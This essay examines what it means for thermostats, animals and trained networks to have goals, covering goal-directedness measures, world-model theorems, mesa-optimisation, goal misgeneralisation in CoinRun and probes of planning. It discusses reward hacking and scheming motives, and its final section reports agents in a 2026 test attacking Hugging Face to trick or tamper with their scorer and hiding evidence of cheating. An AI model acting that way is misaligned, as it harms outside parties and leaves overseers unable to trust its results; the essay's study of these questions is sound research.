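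McGregor and colleagues can't yet say which interpretations are better than others, but they suspect the answer involves limits on what a system can remember or compute. Suppose a driver wants to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he takes the second exit a quarter of the time. No strategy does better given his limited memory, but an observer who didn't know about that limit could think his behaviour was aimless.

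Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also look at the system's inner states. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must act without seeing everything that matters.) By their definition, we can interpret a machine as an agent if we can match each of its states with beliefs about a hidden world. Under this matching, the beliefs must change by Bayes's rule as inputs arrive, and the machine's outputs must be the best actions given those beliefs and some goal.

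Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on whenever the latest reading is "cold". We can interpret the "on" state as certainty that the room is cold, and the goal as warmth. We can also interpret it as certainty that the room is hot, if we add that the thermostat takes the heater for a cooler and wants to be cool. This second interpretation is just as consistent, because it swaps "hot" and "cold" throughout. Biehl and Virgo stress that a consistent interpretation may attribute a wrong model of the world, and that the hidden world and the goal needn't exist outside the interpretation. Consistency isn't enough for the proximate reading, which requires a fact about what the state stands for. We could reject the swapped interpretation because the thermostat's makers built it to keep rooms warm, but this appeals to history as well as to how the thermostat works.

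### Scoring a heater

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's test in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. Their test needs only the system's behaviour and access to its environment, while other tests also use its training history.

Suppose a heater can be on or off, and its room is cold half the time and warm the other half. The goal is worth +1 when the heater is on in the cold or off in the warm, and −1 otherwise. Real agents make mistakes, so the measure allows for every level of competence. At each level, the agent is modelled as otherwise as random as possible. For the heater, this means predicting the right action with some probability *q* and the wrong one with probability 1 − *q*, whatever the temperature.

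If the heater does the right thing in a fraction *a* of cases, its score is the largest value that we can get, by varying *q*, from

*a* log *q* + (1 − *a*) log(1 − *q*) + log 2

The first two terms are the average logarithm of the probability we gave to what the heater did. Adding log 2 subtracts the same average for a random guess, which is log ½ = −log 2. The best choice is *q* = *a*.

| Heater | Fraction right | Score |
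|---|---|---|
| Always tracks the temperature | 1 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Always on | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wired backwards | 0 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues also calculate scores of 0.69 for a mouse that always moves towards a piece of cheese and 0.19 for one that does so 80% of the time. The heater that is always on is perfectly predictable, but the goal doesn't help us predict it, because the heater does the right thing only when the room happens to be cold. That heater would score log 2 for the goal of making the room as hot as possible. The backwards heater scores as high as the good one because its failures are too regular to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give such systems a negative score.

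The measure also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated grid, where it had to reach certain squares without falling off a cliff. The agent's goal-directedness score fell as they enlarged the target area. Success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing a goal when many ways of behaving would achieve it.

The measure improves on Nagel's marks because it quantifies the evidence that behaviour provides, but it doesn't solve his problem cases. Suppose the marble starts to the left or right of the bottom equally often, and we count its direction of roll as its choice. It always rolls towards the bottom, so it scores log 2, the same as the perfect heater. We might object that someone could rewire the heater to choose differently, but nobody could make the marble do so. This difference is close to what Nagel meant by orthogonality, but the formula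 doesn't include it. The salmon scores zero for the goal of reaching its home stream, because a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, and nothing the salmon does can get it to a stream that no longer exists. We could measure its behaviour in a river where the stream still flows, but then we would again be relying on hypothetical behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues discuss several of these limits, including that any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of making exactly the movements it makes. This resembles the trick that let McGregor and colleagues interpret a thermostat as afraid of unnecessary heating. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by choosing goals that concern outcomes rather than the system's own actions, so someone has to decide which outcomes to consider. They think studying a system's inner workings may eventually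 be a better way to find its goals.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Even if behaviour is enough for a goal, some theorists have argued that nothing can behave well enough without representing its surroundings. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, and people still take the title literally. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants that regulation requires an internal model, and counts a thermostat as having a model of the room's temperature.

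The theorem is weaker than the title suggests. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states that the simplest optimal regulator must be a "homomorphic image" of the system it regulates, which roughly means a simplified copy in which each state of the system corresponds to one state of the regulator. "Optimal" means that the regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, so a heater that reliably kept a room at 45°C would count as optimal.

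Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only good regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object to the word "model". They say the theorem shows only that the regulator responds in a fixed way to each state of the system, and that this response could be the same for every state. If leaving a heater on all the time happened to make the room's temperature most predictable, the heater would count as a model of the room.

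Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but the model is part of an observer's interpretation. They call something a good regulator if, from suitable starting conditions, it and its surroundings stay within some desired range for ever, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C. An observer can interpret each state of the regulator as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the conditions that can occur with that state. While the heater is on, for example, the observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at one of the temperatures at which the heater is normally on. They show that such beliefs always change consistently as new readings arrive.

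A doorstop passes this test too. It has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is somewhere in the desired range. Virgo and colleagues accept this result but call the doorstop's model trivial. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and affect what he does next. They have no exact measure separating the two kinds of case. Since the observer also chooses what counts as the desired range, the theorem can't show that the doorstop or the thermostat has a goal of its own.

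### Agents that can pursue many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from continual sensing and acting without any inner copy of the surroundings. Richens and colleagues prove that this can't be the whole story for an agent that succeeds at enough goals with many steps. They make the following assumptions:

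- The environment has a finite number of states, and a suitable series of actions can lead from any state to any other. The probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes.
- The agent can see the environment's full state, has at least two actions to choose from and never acts at random.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, which may consist of up to *n* steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

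Under these assumptions, anyone who can watch what the agent does when given various goals can work out the environment's probabilities. If *P* is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

If a probability is one half, we can estimate it to within 0.075 using an agent whose success rate is at least 90% of the best possible on goals of up to 101 steps. Allowing about four times as many steps halves the maximum error.

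The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.35, after which the door shuts again. We tell a robot either to raise its left arm and then have the door open at most *k* times in 20 presses, or to raise its right arm and then have the door open more than *k* times. A perfect robot chooses the more likely result, so we can infer from its first movement which result that is. The chance of at most 6 openings is 42%, and the chance of at most 7 is 60%, so the robot raises its right arm when *k* is 6 and its left arm when *k* is 7. We can infer from this switch that the probability is about 7/20, even if we have never seen the door.

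Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The estimates still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't see everything, provided *δ* is less than one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the proof requires the agent to make only one informed choice, its first action. After that it can act at random, because with no time limit it will eventually press the button often enough, even if it can never tell that it has achieved its goal.

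The theorem doesn't apply to most of the simple optimisers that people describe as having goals. A thermostat has one goal unless someone turns the dial, and it reacts to one reading at a time. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only pursues results that must follow immediately from its next action, we can't learn anything about the probabilities in its environment, even from perfect success. Such an agent might still have a model, but its success wouldn't show that it did.

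Even for an agent that meets all the conditions, the theorem shows only that its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses a model to plan. A robot could instead look up each goal in an enormous table of first moves. We could work out the door's probability from the table, although no entry stands for 0.35 and the robot never calculates it. The table meets the theorem's condition, but it isn't clear that it contains a representation of the kind the proximate reading requires.

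The theorem also takes the agent's goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare it with two other problems: planning, which works out what to do from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from behaviour and a model. Their method recovers the model from behaviour and a goal. In the door example, we set the goal, and the robot will try for few openings or many, depending on what we ask. Its knowledge of the door would be equally useful for either. A rat that knows a maze perfectly could likewise use that knowledge to find food, a mate or the way out. To learn which it was after, an experimenter would still have to change the value of one of them.

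## Trained neural networks and the objectives they were trained on

The engineers who train a neural network choose the score that training will improve, whereas an experimenter has to discover what a rat wants. Knowing the score does not establish that the trained network aims to raise it. Researchers can test whether it does more directly than biologists can test claims about what animals want, because they can record a network's whole history, run copies of it in altered surroundings and change its inner states.

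### How training changes a network

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the usual method, gradient descent, a training program measures how bad the outputs are with a number called the loss. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

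new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, which multiplies its input. Given the input 2, it should output 6, and the loss is the square of the error. If *w* is 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is then −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises *w* to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76.

In reinforcement learning, the program trains the network using a reward that depends on what the network does, rather than by comparing its outputs with correct ones. Suppose an agent has one weight, *θ*, and goes right with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*θ*) and left otherwise. A simple rule called a policy gradient raises *θ* by step size × reward × (1 − *p*) after the agent goes right, and lowers it by step size × reward × *p* after it goes left. If *θ* starts at 0, *p* is 0.5. With a step size of 1, a reward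 of 1 for going right raises *θ* to 0.5 and *p* to 0.62. If only going right brings a reward, going left never changes *θ*, and the agent eventually goes right almost every time.

The agent learns by a selection process, much as Thorndike's cats did. The single-weight network is less like a product of selection. Mutations generally occur whether or not they would help, but the program calculates which way to change *w*. It doesn't try several values and keep the best, and there is no population whose members reproduce.

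The ultimate reading requires earlier instances of a behaviour to have had the relevant effect. Strictly, this excludes an output that a network gives for the first time because training has moved its weights in that direction. It seems reasonable to extend the reading to such outputs, since the network still has the disposition to produce them because of how that disposition affects the score.

### Optimised to do something, or optimising for it

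Three claims about a trained network are easy to confuse: that training aims at a low loss, that the network behaves as it does because that behaviour scored well, and that the network represents a goal and pursues it.

The first is about the process, and it is more plausible as a literal truth than any similar sentence about natural selection. Nothing in natural selection represents fitness, but a training program calculates the loss and uses it to decide every change. The calculated loss can also be wrong, because the program usually estimates it from a small sample of the data. So on the proximate reading, training arguably does aim at a low loss, though it represents only the loss and not whatever the engineers hoped a low loss would bring.

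The second sentence is the ultimate reading and the third is the proximate one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction between what a system is "optimized" to do and what it "optimizes for". People designed bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap doesn't optimise for anything. The paper calls something an optimiser only if it searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights. A network it produces might also qualify, for instance by searching through possible plans, and the paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

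"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes three objectives. The base objective is the one training uses, the mesa-objective is the one a mesa-optimiser uses in its own search, and the behavioural objective is the one an observer would infer from what the system does. Once training stops, the base objective no longer influences the network's outputs. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door is red. The agent might come to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour wouldn't show which until it met something that separated the two, such as a blue door.

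A mesa-objective is narrower than a goal on the proximate reading. Adams and Dickinson's lightly trained rats had a representation of food that guided their lever pressing, but nothing in the experiment showed that they searched through plans. A network could similarly represent a goal without being a mesa-optimiser.

Hubinger and colleagues compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, but people seldom care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Contraception is the usual example in later discussions. Sexual desire exists because it led to children, but couples who use contraception act on that desire while trying not to conceive.

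This is good evidence that selecting for one thing can produce creatures that pursue another, but weak evidence of how often training will do so. Natural selection changes genes, which build a brain that then learns for years, while training directly changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues didn't expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny, and offered it mainly as an illustration.

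### Reward as a cause of learning

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that the word "reward" misleads people about reinforcement learning. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as its routines for recognising and grasping rubbish. If the robot has no thoughts about the button, the presses don't strengthen any such thoughts. The robot might later work out what the button does, but that alone would give it no reason to seize the button.

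One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for inclusive fitness and didn't produce creatures that optimise it. He adds that training selects equally for anything that always coincides with reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, a disposition to approach red things will score as well as a disposition to approach the object or a desire for reward.

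This resembles Fodor's argument about the frog, but Sober's reply doesn't resolve it. Even if reaching the object, and not its colour, caused the reward, either disposition would have led the agent to reach it. We therefore can't infer which inner state produced a behaviour from what the behaviour was selected for.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. This is a test of behaviour, and he says an agent could pass it without representing reward at all. He argues that reward is unlikely to be the main thing a trained agent values, but he doesn't rule out that some agents will pass the test.

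Turner also confines his argument to policy-gradient methods, in which the agent needn't compare estimates of future reward when it acts. The argument therefore doesn't cover the pricing programs, whose estimates of future profit were representations of their reward. He also says he hadn't analysed language models, which learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. Some of that text discusses reward, so reinforcement could strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. His robot example gives little reason to rule this out.

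In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx finds a related tension in models of natural agents. Theorists want reward to be both a signal that updates behaviour and is simple enough to be innate, and the thing the agent is trying to achieve. A sweet taste, for example, can update a child's behaviour when her goal is to finish her pudding before her brother does.

### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and gets past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, beside a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the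 level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and tested the agent on 50,000 others. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved right, choosing at random whether to jump, got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and getting stuck. In one level, the agent reached the far wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind.

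Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to get coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the original agent was heading for the wall or just going right. They made an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it did so all 114 times it reached the wall. The network had also been trained with a critic, a second part that estimates future reward and helps to train the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, where rewards used to arrive, even though the acting part moved the agent past it. Across 950 images, the coin's visibility made no discernible difference to these estimates.

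On the ultimate reading, "the agent runs right in order to get the coin" is true, since running right persisted in training because it led to coins. It remains true even when the agent runs past a coin, just as a frog that swallows a pellet still snaps in order to catch flies. On the behavioural reading, the sentence is false, and "the agent is trying to get as far right as possible" fits much better, because movements as different as jumping over a pit and dodging a monster both help it get further right.

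None of this establishes the proximate reading. The agent could respond to whatever is on the screen with a suitable movement without representing the right-hand side as a destination. Langosco and colleagues claim only that a plausible alternative objective explains its behaviour. Their formal test for such cases is whether a system's path is more probable for something pursuing a reward than for an arbitrary device, so it is a test of behaviour.

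Agents made similar mistakes in mazes. One had to open chests with keys, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the proportions were reversed, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Another agent had learned to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. In training, "find the yellow thing" and "find the line" had described its task equally well.

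Armstrong and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity by having a second agent generate two hypotheses about what the reward was for. A person looked at a picture illustrating each and chose the one with the coin. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. They don't disclose how their company's method works, but the result fits the diagnosis that the original training levels lacked one piece of information.

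### Which motives would training select?

Moving a coin was enough to separate two descriptions of the CoinRun agent. It is harder to separate the possible motives of a language model, which can do many more things. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris approach the problem with what they call the behavioural selection model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to their original post, explains that it is about "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside an AI system drives its behaviour. The model asks which patterns would choose actions in training that lead to those same patterns having influence once the system is in use. It gives three main answers:

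- Fitness-seekers aim at having that influence for its own sake, or at something closely tied to it, such as reward.
- Schemers aim at some other long-term goal, and seek influence because it would give them the power to achieve that goal.
- Kludges aim at a mixture of things that led to selection in training, such as flattering the user.

At their best, all three behave identically in training, but they may behave very differently afterwards. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes certain tests, and it writes the expected answers into the program, which researchers call reward hacking. If a desire for reward causes this, a more capable version might find quite new ways to get reward, including manipulating people. A kludge that had only learned the trick would be less likely to pursue strategies unlike anything in its training.

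All three have the same ultimate reading, which is that the trick persists because it scored well. The represented goal roughly matches what the selection process favoured only in a fitness-seeker. The model predicts that all three do equally well in training, so researchers would need to know which patterns networks form most easily to work out which one a given network contains. The model also treats patterns as separate competitors, rather like genes, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and two patterns may share many of them.

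The follow-up acknowledges that the model omits an AI system's reflection on its own motives, which may be their main cause. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that most methods for describing an AI model's character don't look for evidence that would distinguish between competing motives. A devaluation test, like those on rats, would be one way to get such evidence.

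### Does retraining count as adapting?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

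Their main example is a mouse on ice, with a square to its left and another to its right. It slides the way it meant to go with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Moving the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1 reverses these numbers. A mouse that has had the chance to learn about the change, and now goes left, meets the definition.

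A thermostat would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They say the same of most networks trained by reinforcement learning. The trained network has fixed weights and won't adapt, but if its actions had different effects during training, the training process would have produced a different network.

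Adaptation by retraining is good evidence for the ultimate reading, but it isn't evidence that the network itself has a goal. If training with the coin elsewhere would have produced different behaviour, the coin's position helps explain the behaviour we see. By the same reasoning, a plover together with natural selection would count as an agent even if its display were a fixed reflex, because plovers would have evolved differently had foxes ignored the display. Kenton and colleagues accept something close to this, saying that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Someone who wants to attribute a goal to the network itself should require it to adapt while its weights stay fixed.

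Biehl and Virgo consider only the machine as it is now, not how it was created. The two approaches answer different questions, so neither seems wrong. Confusion arises when someone shows that the training process adapts and then talks about what the finished network is trying to do.

Kenton and colleagues' treatment of critics shows how this can happen. They model the acting part of a network as an agent that aims to follow the critic's advice, and the critic as another agent that aims to predict reward accurately. This describes how each part changes during training. In the finished CoinRun network, however, the acting part moved the character past the wall where the critic's estimate was highest, and the critic still predicted reward where there was no coin.

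### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

Evidence for the proximate reading has to come from inside a network, and the clearest so far comes from one trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It had learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million steps, without being given a model of the game or a method for planning.

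The researchers used probes, which are simple formulas for predicting something from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network itself seemed to have computed most of the answer.

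The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the network began with a short route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. It appeared to extend its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into carrying out a different plan by altering the activations to insert that plan.

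These states are about future moves, can be mistaken, and guide what the agent does, so they are good candidates for representations. "The agent pushes the box left in order to get it onto the target" is therefore plausibly true on the proximate reading. The evidence doesn't show that the agent represents reward, since a plan can end with a box on a target without representing the points this earns. The experiment also didn't test whether the agent would stop seeking targets if they lost their value.

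In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported planning on a smaller scale in a language model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations included a pattern associated with "rabbit", the word it later used to end the line. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The represented word thus helped determine the words leading up to it, though such a goal lasts only as long as the line.

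### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a more sustained goal in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. It made more mistakes in larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on a habit like the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right.

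In some grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent picked up the key it needed every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, it picked up the key in 17% of attempts. Its weights were the same in both cases, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition the trained model adapted to a change in what its action would achieve.

The agent didn't adapt perfectly. In the grids without a door, 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these attempts, compared with 75.5% when there was no key. One could say it had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or that keys distracted it from its only goal. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness could score each goal separately, but it couldn't show which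 description fits what happens inside the agent.

Arghal and colleagues therefore probed the model's activations too. They recovered a rough map that included the positions of the agent and the goal, and found that the model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activations carried less information about the layout and more about the next move. Probing provides weaker evidence than Bush and colleagues' interventions, because a network can carry information that it doesn't use.

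*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) illustrates the danger of assuming that a state guides a model's behaviour because a probe can read it. From a model's activations late in its reasoning, a probe could predict how settled its choice of action was, with a rank correlation of 0.771, where 1 would be perfect. A baseline using the length of the reasoning reached 0.644. But adding activity associated with a particular action made the model choose that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding random activity. The method may be at fault, since the experiment altered only certain parts of the network and no intervention of this kind is known to work on that model.

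### Belief-like and desire-like states

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks researchers should try to read whole attitudes from a network, not only concepts. A probe may show that a model's activations relate to a locked door without showing whether the model believes the door is locked, wants it locked or is merely considering the possibility. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposes the long-term aim of "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes, wants and considers probable.

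*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) suggests a more cautious vocabulary. A system has a "quasi-desire" for something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that desires it, and "quasi-beliefs" are defined in the same way. This leaves open whether the system has real desires. Quasi-desires belong to the behavioural reading, while a thought log would be evidence for the proximate one.

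Critics of inferring goals from behaviour give reasons to doubt that quasi-desires will be very definite. According to Arghal and colleagues, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such inference becomes less reliable when goals are coarse or underspecified, when the agent is uncertain and when several agents interact. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour reveals less about an agent's goals when the agent's model of the world differs from the real world. For example, an agent that walks away from the exit may not want to leave, or may want to leave but be wrong about where the exit is.

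Thought logging would avoid some of these problems by recording the mistaken belief separately. But desires would be harder to log than beliefs. Researchers can train a probe for beliefs on cases where they know the facts and can expect the model to know them too. They have no independent record of what a model wants, so they would have to label their examples using the model's instructions, statements or behaviour, and the probe might learn to detect only those.

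### What an agent's stated reasons show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks or shared credentials.

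The investigators took these reasons from the agents' chains of thought, which the models write before they act. This is better evidence than the behaviour alone, which would fit any of the reasons. But a written reason may not have affected what the agent did, and the same is true of the concerns about price wars that a pricing model wrote down.

Researchers could test this by running copies of an agent from the point just before it joined and giving some of them a full and convincing account of the scorer. If the agent had only wanted to learn how the scorer worked, those copies should lose interest in joining, just as a rat loses interest in food once it has been fed enough. Researchers could also edit the stated reason and see whether the agent acts differently.

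Greenblatt also says that agents tried in many ways to hide evidence of cheating in their transcripts, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Instead, they mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. An agent may act the same way whether it is hiding evidence from a scorer or from people, so the claim rests heavily on what the agents wrote. If an agent was concerned only about the scorer, it should stop hiding the evidence when told that a person, and no scorer, would read its transcript.

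Most of the agents in the investigation ran on one internal model, but they gave different reasons for joining. Their motives therefore seem to belong to particular runs, each with its own task and message history, and not simply to the shared weights. Saying that "the model" wanted to understand the scorer would require evidence that the same goal recurs across many tasks.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR recommends investigating both how an agent's reasoning developed, which is a proximate question, and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which is an ultimate one. METR's transcripts came almost entirely from a single week in July. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, which was outside the investigation's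 scope. If using the boards raised the agents' scores, that would help explain why agents were still using them in July, but it wouldn't show what any particular agent was trying to achieve.
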